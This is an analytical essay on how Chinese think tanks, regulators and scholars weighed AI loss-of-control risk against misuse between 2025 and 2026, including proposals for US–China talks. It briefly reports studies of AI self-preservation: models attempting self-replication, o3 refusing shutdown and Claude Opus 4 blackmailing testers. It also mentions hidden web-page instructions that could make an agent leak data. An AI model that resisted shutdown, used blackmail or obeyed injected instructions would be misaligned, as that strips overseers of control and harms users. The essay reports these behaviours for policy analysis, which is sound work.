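TC260 issued a guide to AI emergencies on 22 September. It has four levels of severity, according to Issue 23 of Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China*. The example for the highest level is large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security, and the example for the next level down is a mass leak of sensitive personal data. The guide covers harmful content, data breaches and cyberattacks but doesn't mention loss of control. Companies would have to train response teams, monitor their models, suspend a service if necessary and report serious incidents. Concordia AI points out that the same routines could later be used for more serious emergencies.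 TC260 had recommended circuit breakers but had not yet specified when a loss of control would justify using them.

### Why CAICT gave loss of control a low rank

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the industry ministry's think tank, published a 58-page safety report on 24 November. CAICT helps to set national standards, tests models and drafted the companies' safety pledge. According to issue 24 of *AI Safety in China*, CAICT's researchers proposed ranking risks by the severity of the harm, its likelihood and "technological maturity", which seems to mean how far the technology behind the risk has developed.

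| Priority | Example | Severity | Likelihood | Technological maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | None named; risks already visible in current systems | High | High | Already in use |
| Medium | Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries | Relatively low | High | High |
| Medium-low | Self-awareness and loss of control in AGI | Very high | Low in the near term | Low |
| Low | Applications still at the proof-of-concept stage; threats of limited scope | Limited in some cases | Not given | Early in some cases |

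CAICT therefore accepts that loss of control could be worse than any other risk in the table, but still ranks it below a chatbot leaking data. It adds that loss of control deserves long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

To see how this can happen, suppose an official gives each grade a score from one to three and adds up the scores. These scores are invented, but they reproduce CAICT's order. A risk graded high on severity, likelihood and maturity gets nine. The data leak gets one for severity and three each for likelihood and maturity, for a total of seven. Loss of control gets three for severity and one each for the other two, for a total of five.

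Without the technological maturity variable, the data leak and loss of control would tie at four points each. Including both maturity and likelihood largely counts the same thing twice, because the main reason to think AGI won't escape control soon is that nobody has built it yet.

The three-point severity scale is also a problem, because the worst possible outcome counts only three times as much as a minor one. If a leak is 90 percent likely and does one unit of damage, while a permanent loss of control is 0.1 percent likely and does 100,000 units, the expected damage is 0.9 units from the leak and 100 from the loss of control. Qi Haotian's two-level scale had a similar defect, since it put medical errors and war in the same category.

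The best defence of CAICT's medium-to-low priority for loss of control is that CAICT was ranking work for regulators, not dangers to humanity. Regulators can check a chatbot for leaks now, but they can't inspect an AGI that doesn't exist. If so, the ranking means only that work on loss of control can wait. Waiting would be fine if people could prepare quickly once the danger got closer, but developing reliable tests for deception or reaching an agreement between China and the United States could take many years. A danger 15 years away would be rated unlikely in the near term every year until it was perhaps too late to prepare.

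CAICT's evidence about the danger itself is not very good either. Its researchers divide frontier risks into "alignment resistance" and self-awareness. As evidence of self-awareness, they cite AI agents that talked to each other in a non-human language, but two programs can switch to a more convenient code without being aware of anything.

The report leaves out nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. This surprised Concordia AI, since CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had warned about them in Shanghai that July. Three days after the report, the State Council published an arms control white paper that called the combination of AI and dual-use chemicals an "increasingly prominent" risk. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a separate January report on safety governance, may explain the omission. It says the probability of events such as the use of AI in biochemical weapons is hard to calculate. Such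 risks are hard to assess with a method that needs a likelihood, although CAICT did estimate one for loss of control.

### The evidence from tests

CAICT's ranking fits what it had been able to measure. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) reports that CAICT tested 15 open-source coding models in July 2025 (two from DeepSeek, nine from Alibaba and four from Zhipu). It rated one model's risk as controllable, three as low, nine as medium and two as high. People without expertise got working attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts, and 9.5 percent of outputs could do real harm without any changes. When testers used more advanced tricks, the models refused less than 40 percent of the time.

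No comparable figure exists for the chance that an AI escapes human direction, but researchers did have some evidence about behaviour that could lead there. Shanghai AI Laboratory put 21 language models into situations where copying themselves might seem useful, such as when the system was overloaded or someone reduced the resources they ran on. Its researchers checked whether a model recognised a problem, formed the intention to copy itself, succeeded, and then verified that the copy had solved the problem. More than half of the models showed a tendency towards uncontrolled self-replication, according to issue 23 of Concordia AI's newsletter. Because the scenarios made copying attractive, the result is better evidence of what models will try than of whether they could get out of a well-guarded data centre.

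CAICT's own January report cites American experiments of the same kind. OpenAI's o3 refused to shut down in 7 of 100 tests, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in up to 84 percent of runs of a scenario in which testers were about to switch it off. CAICT's researchers conclude that people should admit the limits of what they know about AI safety. But they also welcome a worldwide move from "macro" risks towards the problems that hold back industry. One of their examples is the decision to call the Paris meeting an "action" summit instead of a safety summit.

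Concordia AI's new Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform also brought the subject to a wider public that November, with coverage in People's Daily and the South China Morning Post.

CAICT's low ranking of loss of control would be a sign of waning concern only if it had previously ranked the risk higher. The best indication of its earlier view is its testing record, which is mixed. The first version of its safety benchmark, in April 2024, included questions about models' appetite for power and hostility to humanity, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* (2026). The update for early 2025 reported only on hallucination, meaning false statements that a model presents as fact. Jeffrey Ding, who writes ChinAI, at first concluded that the benchmark now covered little else, then found that he had missed the tests of coding models.

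On 10 February 2026, less than three months after the medium-to-low ranking, CAICT released version 2.0 of the benchmark, which this time included loss of control, along with deception, self-awareness and misuse in dangerous fields. Issue 26 of *AI Safety in China* calls it the most comprehensive overhaul so far, but adds that the tests announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the new version. The first results concerned AI agents on phones and other devices. CAICT had promised to test for loss of control but had not said when.

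### A plan for a global emergency

In the same month as CAICT's ranking, a group at the World Internet Conference, a large annual event that the CAC organises, proposed a system for dealing with the worst cases. *为人类共同福祉构建全球人工智能安全与治理体系* ("Building a Global AI Safety and Governance System for the Common Well-being of Humanity"; Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls for the United Nations to be at the centre of this system. The computer scientist Zeng Yi led the work with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University. The roughly 40 contributors included the legal scholar Zhang Linghan and two people from CAICT.

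Under the proposal, as Concordia AI's newsletter describes it, governments would first agree on which uncontrollable risks threaten human survival, and jointly restrict AI in sensitive work on weapons. They would then share tests and platforms for detecting trouble early. Finally, they would have emergency protocols so that, if a catastrophic risk arose, they could suspend dangerous experiments and stop the use of a model. This is a fairly concrete version of the monitoring and preparation that CAICT's researchers had asked for in general terms.

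Zeng and colleagues looked for lessons in other fields. They took inspection and accident reporting from the International Atomic Energy Agency, regular scientific assessment from the UN's climate panel, and rapid information sharing from the World Health Organization. They also looked at trade, aviation and shipping. They warned against copying any of these bodies outright, because AI spreads further and changes faster. Su Ruolin and Jia Kai had rejected nuclear-style controls earlier in the year, but accident reporting doesn't depend on AI resembling uranium, so their objections mostly don't apply to this proposal.

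The group's statistics are less persuasive. Zeng and colleagues write that recorded AI incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. Over 60 percent concerned matters such as robustness, digital security, privacy and transparency. These figures show that AI causes more trouble as more people use it, but not whether a threat to human survival has become more likely.

The politics were also unfavourable. At a Security Council meeting in September, the White House official Michael Kratsios had said that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI. If American laboratories could ignore an emergency halt, it would not stop the most likely sources of an emergency. Support in Beijing was uncertain too, since official accounts of the conference's opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI and did not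 mention AI safety.

Li Yan, who directs the institute for technology and cybersecurity at the state think tank CICIR, put loss of control near the top of her concerns. In an interview about US–China technology competition, covered in issue 23 of *AI Safety in China*, she named two global dangers: people losing control of advanced AI systems that teach themselves, and technological uncertainty causing great powers to misjudge each other and slide into a confrontation they couldn't stop.

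Li spent most of the interview attacking American policy, accusing the United States of treating China as it once treated the Soviet Union and Japan. She could have made that case without mentioning runaway AI. Her view is also hard to reconcile with CAICT's, though part of the disagreement over loss of control may come from the two institutions' different jobs. CAICT advises a ministry that promotes industry and needs to know which products to check first. CICIR works on threats to the state, where analysts routinely take unlikely disasters seriously.

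### Legal scholars turn to Chinese developers

Zhou Hui, of the law institute at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, drew the strongest conclusion from the possibility of loss of control. In a Chinese academic journal, he cited scientists' warnings that a misaligned superintelligence could threaten human survival. He wanted the law to let the State Council suspend the development or deployment of specific high-risk AI technologies, with strict criteria to prevent abuse of this "safety valve". He also rejected the idea that China could develop AI first and regulate it later, according to issue 24 of *AI Safety in China*.

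In his essay, Zhou mainly argues for a comprehensive AI law, though he admits that Chinese lawyers disagree on whether one is needed. Even so, his proposal would bind Chinese companies. Cai Cuihong and Wang Xingfu had also warned Chinese readers about threats to human survival, but neither had suggested an institution that could stop a Chinese laboratory.

Zhou and Zhang Linghan, who led the two rival groups that had drafted model AI laws, also wrote together in *Science* that year, with co-authors from Alibaba and DeepSeek. They defended China's exemptions for research and open-source models but suggested "a more cautious approach" to frontier models because of the extreme risks of misuse. They told Chinese developers to be more transparent about their safety measures and to back them with evidence.

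Both groups followed this up in Chinese in early 2026. The CASS scholars previewed a fourth version of their model law, which would require developers to monitor and assess their models to prevent catastrophic crises from loss of control or cascading failures. Zhang's university called for safety standards, early warning, emergency procedures and accountability for extreme risks. Both groups had clearly become more interested in extreme risk since their earlier drafts, which centred on promoting the industry. Concordia AI cautions, however, that it was still unclear whether China would pass such a law.

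Other scholars concentrated on misuse. Xiao Xi, dean of international and public affairs at Jilin University, warned in a journal article that AI models with their safeguards removed could help terrorists reconstruct dangerous biological materials. She wanted stronger cooperation through the UN and noted that the Biological Weapons Convention has no binding verification system. Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, of Tongji University's law school, thought open models didn't urgently need regulation yet, but that a jump in capability could quickly change this. They proposed a permanent centre to assess these models by capability and how far they could spread, with the highest tier for capable models that malicious people could easily obtain. Fu Ying had left open when a developer should stop publishing weights, and these tiers at least offer a way to decide.

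### Agents, standards and a crisis workshop

In February and March 2026, officials focused much of their attention on OpenClaw, an AI agent that had spread rapidly in China. The emergency centre warned that hidden instructions on a web page could make it leak data, and that it could misinterpret what its user wanted. The Ministry of State Security published a safety guide to it, the "Safe Lobster Farming Manual". These failures of control are small compared with what Zhou Hui had in mind, but they gave officials a reason to write rules for software that acts on its own.

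TC260 set up a working group on AI safety on 20 March. Its chair, Zhou Bowen, directs Shanghai AI Laboratory and was one of many contributors to *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a technical report from February. The laboratory's researchers assess models for cyber offence, manipulation, strategic deception, self-replication and "uncontrolled AI R&D". At the group's first meeting, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". TC260's list of priorities for the year, published on 4 April, includes agent safety and risk grading but has no separate item on loss of control.

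CISS and I-AIIG, the two Tsinghua institutes, continued to work on emergencies. In February, they co-hosted a workshop with Concordia AI, Carnegie and two Oxford groups on preparing for AI-driven crises, alongside the Munich Security Conference. Their closed meeting in Shanghai the previous July had covered a similar subject. In *Bengio Leads 2026 International AI Safety Report*, Liu and Yuan (2026), two research assistants at Fudan, introduced the report's new edition by asking whether people had become safer since the year before. Their article shows that the center was following the scientific debate, but not what its senior scholars thought.

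The computer scientist Zhang Ya-Qin said in a December lecture, published in March, that the risk of someone misusing AI for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons had already risen from "low" to "medium". But he expected truly autonomous AGI to take another 15 to 20 years.

### London puts misuse first

Zhang took part in the fifth IDAIS meeting, in London from 17 to 19 April 2026, with Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reproduces their statement in Chinese and English. It is almost entirely about misuse. The signatories predict that groups or individuals with minimal capacity will gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, and say frontier AI can already find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and browser. They expect biological misuse to follow on a slower timeline. The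 English text mentions loss of control over increasingly autonomous AI once, near the end, as one of the later risks for which cyberattacks should serve as a warning.

Nine months earlier, the Shanghai meeting in the same series had focused on AI that deceives people and escapes their control. The London signatories had shifted to what seemed most urgent, somewhat as CAICT had. But they didn't rank any of these dangers below economic growth or ordinary data leaks, and they demanded more of developers than CAICT did.

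The signatories wanted governments and developers to agree on levels of cyber capability at which a model must be tested and its release may have to wait. They wanted a legal compact to enforce this because they thought voluntary promises weren't enough. Developers would check the identity of people who use the most dangerous capabilities, and give trusted defenders early access so that they could fix weaknesses first. For biology, the signatories asked for compulsory screening of orders for synthetic genetic material, and for tiered oversight like that for laboratories that handle pathogens.

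They criticised open weights because nobody can undo a release and people routinely bypass the safeguards. They recommended filtering dangerous biological knowledge out of the training data, but said this would only slow its spread. Yao and Zhang come from the same circle of worried experts as Fu Ying, so evidently not everyone in it agreed with her defence of openness in Paris.

The Chinese text is sometimes more alarming than the English. The English says some damage is "now likely", while the Chinese says it is now hard to avoid. At the end, the English puts "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" at stake, but the Chinese has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives, probably because of a translator's error.

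The prediction about cyberattacks also shows how quickly a judgement of likelihood can go out of date. In late 2025, Chinese researchers tested seven frontier models in realistic hacking exercises. None got past real defences such as web firewalls, and the researchers concluded that current models posed no significant threat in real-world attacks. A ranking based on those tests would have given serious AI cyberattacks a low likelihood, about half a year before they were called imminent at the London meeting. CAICT's low estimate for loss of control could also become outdated.

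The statement is weaker evidence about governance scholars than about scientists. Tsinghua AIR says that governance experts also signed, but names only scientists.

### Xue Lan on rules that can change later

Xue Lan, the dean of I-AIIG, gave his own views on 30 April at a public meeting on existential risk that Senator Bernie Sanders convened on Capitol Hill. Tsinghua I-AIIG's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026) reports his answers. Xue said international efforts on AI risk were fragmented and not effective enough, because people may not see the risks coming, the technology moves faster than governance, and geopolitics keeps the leading AI countries apart. He called the idea of a US–China race inaccurate and wanted the two countries to work together on safety standards and "protocols for emergencies".

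When Sanders asked what China itself was doing, Xue described its approach as "agile and adaptive". Agile governance, Xue said, means acting quickly, even if the first rules have holes, because officials can "update later anyway". It also means that government and companies should deal with risks together instead of as adversaries, and that officials should prefer a nudge to heavy punishment except where there is a "clear danger to public interests". Adaptive governance means learning by doing. China began with principles, passed laws on data and cybersecurity, and then added rules for new technologies such as language models, rather than attempting one comprehensive law.

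This is a sensible way to regulate most of what AI does, but it fails where nobody can undo a mistake, as do Dong Ting's competing national rules. Xue's exception for clear danger doesn't fully solve this problem, because an AI that deceived its developers might look safe until it was too late to correct the rules.

The joint statements that Xue signed in 2024 and 2025 put more of the burden on developers to show that their systems are safe. On Capitol Hill, he didn't say when a Chinese company should have to show this before release. He could reasonably combine the two approaches, with flexible rules for most AI and strict ones for the few systems that might do irreversible harm. The London signatories had made that distinction eleven days earlier for cyber and biological misuse, writing that preparing before capabilities emerge "must now be the default posture".

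## Proposals for US–China AI talks: May to July 2026

In April 2026, the American company Anthropic disclosed Claude Mythos, a model that could find and exploit software weaknesses on its own, and said it would not release the model broadly because people might misuse it. By mid-May, the Chinese and American presidents had agreed to start government talks on AI, and several Chinese scholars had published proposals for what such talks should cover. They wrote mainly about hackers, terrorists and misunderstandings between the two governments. Most also mentioned loss of control, which a state think tank warned could set off crises in several fields at once.

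### An agreement without an agenda

The two governments had not formally discussed AI risk since 2024. When Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, China raised AI as an area for cooperation, but they did not discuss it in depth and no talks followed, according to CNAS (2026). On 7 May 2026 a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry about a press report that official AI talks were coming. The ministry said it had no information, according to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*

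Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. On 19 May the ministry said the two presidents had agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI, but it announced no agenda (Zhu 2026, *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table*). Officials on the two sides seemed to want different ones. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, wanted to stop powerful models from reaching non-state actors. Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, wanted a "race to the top" on safety and said the two sides should check the brakes before setting off. Xie's approach would allow for a much wider range of subjects than Bessent's, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

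In the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026), Ryan Hass called the 2024 government talks "shambolic" because the two delegations had arrived with different expectations. He wanted diplomats to agree on the subjects first this time. Bessent had said the new talks could start within four to eight weeks, but on 1 July, almost seven weeks after the summit, Hass still spoke of them as a future event.

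The proposals appeared between 11 and 14 May, before the ministry confirmed the agreement. They are therefore advice to two governments that might talk, and can't show what the scholars thought of the agreement.

### How far Washington had moved

American officials sounded different from the year before, when Vice President Vance, in Paris, had mocked concern about safety. Bessent counted the planned AI talks among the summit's three main achievements. He also said the government was consulting Google and OpenAI about when they would release their next models, according to *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), an analysis by three research assistants at Fudan's AI governance centre, CGAIG. China Books Review's *Before parity* noted the irony that the United States had dismissed AI safety only months earlier.

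The 2025 AI Action Plan had already named cyberattacks and biological weapons as dangers of frontier models. Washington now also wanted to discuss these dangers with China, whose influence in international bodies the plan had set out to resist. But it still wanted the US to lead in AI. Bessent said Washington could hold talks because "we are in the lead", and he hoped to spread American values in AI around the world. Shortly before the summit, the White House accused groups based mainly in China of large-scale distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A House committee also advanced a bill to tighten controls on chipmaking equipment.

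The Fudan research assistants mostly agree. They describe Washington's approval of some chip sales to about ten Chinese companies as a compromise between America's desire for the Chinese market and its reluctance to give China a steady supply of advanced computing power. They overstate the change when they write that Washington had for the first time publicly accepted China as an equal, since by their own account Bessent said the Chinese were "substantially behind us".

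The White House issued an executive order and a memorandum on AI security in June. The four texts discussed next had already appeared, so they could not reflect these measures.

### Xiao Qian on accidents that look like attacks

Xiao Qian of CISS published two articles just before the summit. *Beyond the AI Race* makes three objections to framing AI development as a race. This framing hides how much each country's AI still depends on foreign research, talent and supply chains. It rewards speed, so people share less information about risks. It also makes each government more likely to see the other's precautions as hostile.

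Her point about speed matters most for catastrophic risk, and Xue Lan and his co-authors made much the same point in 2023. But Xiao expects too much from a change of language. A company that fears a faster rival will still hurry even if diplomats stop calling AI development a race. Xi himself told the Politburo in April 2025 that China needed to win superiority in AI.

She names cyberattacks, biological misuse and the growing abilities of non-state actors as the most pressing risks. She had named the same three at a conference in Shanghai, according to a summary published on 6 May (Xiao 2026, *Framing AI as a Race Is Strategically Counterproductive for Global Risk Governance*). Her most interesting argument in *Beyond the AI Race* is that a government that distrusts its rival may mistake an accidental AI failure for an attack. Such a failure could come from bad data, a false output or an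 unexpected interaction with another system.

Suppose an AI agent helping to run a power grid shuts part of it down by mistake during a military stand-off, and officials have to decide within hours whether it was sabotage. If such failures are a hundred times as common as attacks and look the same at first, about 99 percent of these incidents will be accidents. Officials who already expect an attack may overlook this, and the speed of AI systems may leave them little time to find the cause.

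Xiao thinks a sweeping framework for cooperation "may be unrealistic", so she proposes smaller steps. Experts would compare ways of testing AI for safety and agree on terms. The two countries would hold exercises, together or in parallel, in which a system fails and someone misinterprets the failure. They would also explore a channel for discussing incidents whose cause is unclear. Her model is the Cold War, when Washington and Moscow set up hotlines and signed arms control agreements despite their rivalry.

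A hotline works only if the recipient believes the caller, and a government that had launched an attack would also call it a malfunction. Xiao does not say what evidence the two sides should exchange. System logs might help, but they could also reveal how a country protects its power grid. The Cold War precedent is also less encouraging than she suggests, because crises helped bring about those controls, as Su Ruolin and Jia Kai had noted.

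Xiao (2026) is clearer about what she wants from Washington in her other article, *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*. She asks for a "shift in mindset", meaning that Washington should stop treating every part of AI governance as a matter of containing China. She says both countries have a responsibility to reduce the risks, but she makes no similar request of Beijing, which she describes as open to dialogue.

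She had used stronger language in March, when she wrote in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) that the two countries must not jointly contribute to "systemic, or even existential, risk". The word "existential" appears in neither of the May articles, and she mentions loss of control once, as a subject that Chinese and American experts discuss in unofficial meetings. She probably did not change her mind in ten weeks. Someone who wants two presidents to agree will naturally begin with terrorists and hackers, because neither side has any reason to defend them.

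Her main worry in 2024 was that AI in weapons might lead two nuclear powers into war. She still holds it, but now extends it to any AI system whose failure could look deliberate. CISS reprinted her second article in English and Chinese in June, so she was evidently willing to make the argument in China.

### Sun Chenghao on what human control covers

Sun Chenghao, Xiao's colleague at CISS, builds on the one substantial agreement the two governments already had, that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, Sun (2026) wants to extend it to more countries and weapons and work out what it requires in practice.

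China and the United States would widen the principle by persuading Britain, France and Russia to adopt it and by taking it to the United Nations. They might also apply it to other strategic weapons powerful enough to deter an enemy. Sun admits that nobody has defined which weapons these are, and suggests that unofficial experts start by defining them.

His proposal for deepening the agreement is more interesting, because "human control" is vague. Before a leader decides whether to launch, sensors have to detect a possible attack, software may combine their signals, and advisers have to judge whether the attack is real and prepare a list of responses. Either country could use AI for much of this work without breaking the agreement. A president who has ten minutes to decide and a computer assessment that is wrong but rated as highly certain is formally in control, but has little chance of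 noticing the mistake.

Sun wants the two sides to break nuclear systems and conflict scenarios down into such steps and identify the risks at each one. He thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications is unrealistic, and that AI may bring some benefits there. The governments would therefore need red lines that both can accept, but he does not propose any.

He acknowledges that the plan could fail because neither country wants to reveal how its nuclear forces work, neither can easily check what the other does, and they don't trust each other. He therefore advises against rushing into substantive military talks, although officials would probably need such talks to examine a command system step by step. Unofficial experts could work on an imaginary system, which would at least give officials a list of questions.

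Sun also relies on political conditions that could change quickly. He hopes that Trump's wish to be seen as a peace president will help. He takes the October 2025 meeting in South Korea as a sign that Washington accepts the need to keep working with China on AI, though according to CNAS the leaders barely discussed AI. Sun's *Great Power Rivalry, Shared Responsibilities*, published the same week, makes the more modest case that narrow cooperation can still be stabilising.

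Outside the military field, he lists loss of control over advanced AI first among shared technical problems, then adds biological risks and terrorists' use of AI. This is new for him, since in 2024 he wanted less alarm about existential risk. But he lists chatbots' hallucinations in the same sentence as loss of control, and nothing in the article suggests that he considers one worse than the other, or either urgent.

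He asks Beijing to do everything he asks of Washington. He wants both to see themselves as "co-risk bearers" as well as competitors.

### Cai Cuihong's three conditions

Cai Cuihong of Fudan set out terms on which China would accept cooperation. Cai (2026), in *Shared safety responsibility*, published in China Daily on 14 May, says these should be reciprocity, clear boundaries and openness to other countries. She begins with the balance of power. Citing a Stanford report, she gives the United States 59 notable AI models in 2025 and China 35. (The research assistants at her own centre cited the same report eleven days later and gave 50 and 30, perhaps because they counted only companies.)

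Cai uses "reciprocity" to mean that neither country should write the standards and then inspect the other. China could compare test methods with the United States, use shared terms for risks and exchange accident reports. It would not accept American test results as an international standard, or let safety checks become an excuse for intrusive audits of a model's weights, training data or engineering.

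This condition does little harm to work on misuse. A tester can find out whether a model will help someone write attack code by asking it. Many leading Chinese models are also open-weight, so Americans can examine their parameters without permission. But the condition is a serious obstacle to work on loss of control. A model that deceives its developers might behave well whenever it recognises a test, and researchers would then want to look inside it and find out how it was trained. The statement that Fu Ying and Xue Lan signed in Beijing in 2024 called for international audits. Cai objects mainly to one-sided audits, so she might accept audits that applied equally to both countries, but she does not propose any.

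Her second condition would limit the talks to high-risk subjects such as cyberattacks, critical infrastructure, nuclear command and loss of control over autonomous systems. She warns governments against using AI security as an "all-purpose justification" for restricting civilian AI, open-source models, cloud services, research exchanges or the movement of talent.

The fear is reasonable, given how often Washington has cited security when restricting Chinese technology. But civilian models can also be put to dangerous uses. Cai herself worries that small groups could use AI agents to carry out attacks that once required a state. Such a group would probably download an ordinary model, so a rule that exempted open models would miss the easiest route to an attack. Taken literally, Bessent's plan to keep powerful models from non-state actors would restrict civilian use too, because Chinese companies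 would have to stop publishing the weights of their most capable models.

She also writes that many risks will become visible only once people use AI widely and across borders. That is a good argument for caution about open weights, though she doesn't draw this conclusion.

Cai's third condition is openness. She wants the United Nations, standards bodies and groups such as BRICS to take part, and developing countries to help write the rules. This would make the rules more legitimate, but urgent limits on a handful of frontier laboratories would probably come sooner if fewer governments had to agree.

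Cai's proposal could easily fail, because the American position on the day her article appeared was close to what she said China would refuse. Bessent wanted to put American best practices and values into AI models and then roll them out to the world.

Cai sounded more alarmed in her 2025 Chinese-language journal article, where she called loss of control and superintelligence a survival challenge for all humanity. In her China Daily op-ed, she mentioned loss of control several times, mostly in connection with weapons, other autonomous systems and the competition itself, and did not mention superintelligence. The difference may not mean much, because an op-ed is much shorter than a journal article.

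### CICIR on how loss of control could spread

The state think tank CICIR treated loss of control the most seriously of the four. *The Great Changes in the World* (2026), by a group from its American studies institute, is mostly about how China and the United States can coexist while the old international order breaks down. It blames the breakdown partly on the United States abandoning a system it built.

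On AI, the group cited the International AI Safety Report and gave Mythos as an example of how fast general-purpose AI is advancing. According to a summary by AI Safety in China, they warned that losing control of AI could cause nuclear, biological, information, financial and social crises. They also argued that only China and the United States have the resources and influence to lead other countries towards effective governance.

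It makes sense to treat loss of control as a danger that crosses these fields, because banks, hospitals and armies may all use versions of the same few models, and a fault in one model could appear in many places at once. Governments usually assign nuclear weapons, disease and banking to separate ministries, each of which might see only part of the problem. CAICT's ranking the previous November had listed loss of control as one risk among several, to monitor after more immediate ones. If CICIR is right, loss of control could also make several of the others worse.

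The essay's date suggests that it reflects more than a few scholars' opinions. The group proposed a framework for "constructive" US–China "strategic stability" on 13 May. Xi proposed a relationship of that name to Trump the next day, according to CISS's *Da Wei Publishes Article in Contemporary International Relations* (2026). The authors very probably knew of his proposal in advance, so their essay is weak evidence of what they privately believe, but fairly good evidence that Chinese officials were content to have loss of control on the bilateral agenda.

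The request to Washington is correspondingly large, since the US would have to accept China as an equal partner in a stable relationship and lead global AI governance jointly with it. Other Chinese scholars might also object, since Sun and Cai both explicitly reject anything that looks like a two-country club. The bigger danger is that AI talks tied to the whole relationship will stop whenever the relationship goes badly. This is why Xiao wants to separate managing AI risks from competition over capabilities. The Fudan research assistants, by contrast, call chip exports the most easily verified test of both sides' sincerity in the AI talks. Using that test would make cooperation on safety depend on the two countries' hardest trade dispute.

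### Mythos as a danger and as a closed club

CICIR's essay was not the institution's only comment on Mythos. Li (2026), in *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives*, published on 4 June, treated it mainly as a threat to China's independence. Li Yan directs the president's office at CICIR. (The byline gives a different post from that of the CICIR scholar Li Yan who had earlier named loss of control as a global danger, so they may be two people whose names look alike in English.)

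Li acknowledges that Anthropic feared misuse and that Mythos could break into critical systems in sectors such as finance and energy. But Li argues that Anthropic created an exclusive club by sharing Mythos only with the American and British governments and companies such as Amazon, Apple and Google. Li concludes that China needs its own advanced AI and should show the world a better way to govern the technology.

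This is unfair to Anthropic in one respect, because the company held back a dangerous model and gave trusted defenders early access, as Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and the other London signatories had asked developers to do in April. But Li has a point about who counts as a trusted defender, and a decision that reduces misuse can also increase mistrust. A Chinese bank may use the same operating systems as an American one, and if only the American bank can use Mythos to find their weaknesses, the Chinese bank will stay exposed for longer.

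The US–China talks could address this by arranging for the company that finds a flaw to share the details, but not the model, with affected companies in both countries. Li doesn't consider such an arrangement, and spends the rest of the article on American dominance and China's advantages. The May essay shows that others at CICIR also saw Mythos as a reason to cooperate, though Li's article alone would suggest that the model had made the institute more interested in winning.

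### Whom Concordia AI quotes

Concordia AI, an organisation that promotes AI safety, collected the four May texts for English readers in its newsletter. Its selection gives a more favourable picture than a wider one would, since readers who rely on it will find only scholars who want talks. Li's article is missing because it came out after the newsletter did.

The summaries in AI Safety in China are accurate on most points, but they make small changes of emphasis. They report that Xiao called a sweeping framework unrealistic, but she wrote that it "may be" unrealistic. They also narrow Sun's concern about advanced AI systems in general to AI agents.

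The organisation's aims have changed less than the people it quotes. In its 2024 survey, the experts who spoke of extinction or loss of control were mostly computer scientists, such as Gao Wen and Zhu Songchun. In May 2026 it quoted foreign policy specialists. Besides the four texts, it mentioned Fu Ying, who had urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference in February, and Zhao Hai of CASS, who had called in January for the two governments to resume their AI talks. This shows that Chinese governance scholars willing to discuss these risks in public had become easy to find. It doesn't prove that foreign policy specialists had become more worried, since a summit attracts them anyway.

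Americans also made the case in China for taking loss of control seriously. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) describe doing so on a visit about two weeks before the summit. Dong Ting had suggested in 2025 that existential risk was an American story, but the Americans on this trip were private researchers, while the Treasury Secretary talked about non-state actors.

### What Xi and the laboratories said in Shanghai

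The World AI Conference opened in Shanghai on 17 July, and Xi gave the keynote for the first time. He said that people must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", in the translation MIRI quotes. The official summary of his April 2025 Politburo speech had named no specific risk, but Chinese scholars could now cite him on loss of control.

In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) found that Chinese frontier developers generally treated safety as obeying government rules. People close to the regulators told them that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information. The developers largely left loss of control out of their priorities, though some safety institutes were paying it more attention. The regulators were not much concerned with catastrophic misuse.

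These are impressions from unnamed contacts at one conference, and they describe developers and officials rather than scholars. Still, they fit Alex Colville's account of Chinese safety standards and explain why Xiao and Sun might keep their proposals narrow. Graylin and colleagues think proposals about loss of control are unlikely to get far with China, but joint work against people who misuse AI in cyber, biological or chemical attacks might. Xiao has led with the same subjects since the spring. David Edelman, an American member of the CISS–Brookings dialogue, said on Brookings's podcast that Chinese counterparts also worried about bioterrorism with AI.

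Several developers argued that American chip controls make AI less safe, because a laboratory short of computing power will cut back on testing. That is possible, but the argument is also convenient for companies that want chips. A laboratory with more chips could just as easily use them to train a more capable model. The claim would be more convincing if the developers had promised to use a fixed share of any new supply for safety tests.

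More useful ideas came from a session on cooperation over AGI. The speakers argued that China and the United States don't need the same laws if they can connect their systems. The two countries could agree on categories for AI incidents, a common form for reporting them and a threshold at which a report becomes urgent. Each side would also accept some of the other's test results. The participants cited the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, in which the American and Soviet navies set rules for ships and aircraft operating close to each other. The session's proposal is considerably more specific than Xiao's for an incident channel and meets Cai's demand for reciprocity, but it doesn't solve the problem of a government lying in its reports.

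Others at the conference supported an international standard for safety tests, modelled on the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, though the visitors had not raised the idea. Edelman had pointed out in Geneva that private companies developed AI, so governments do not have the monopoly over it that they had over nuclear weapons.

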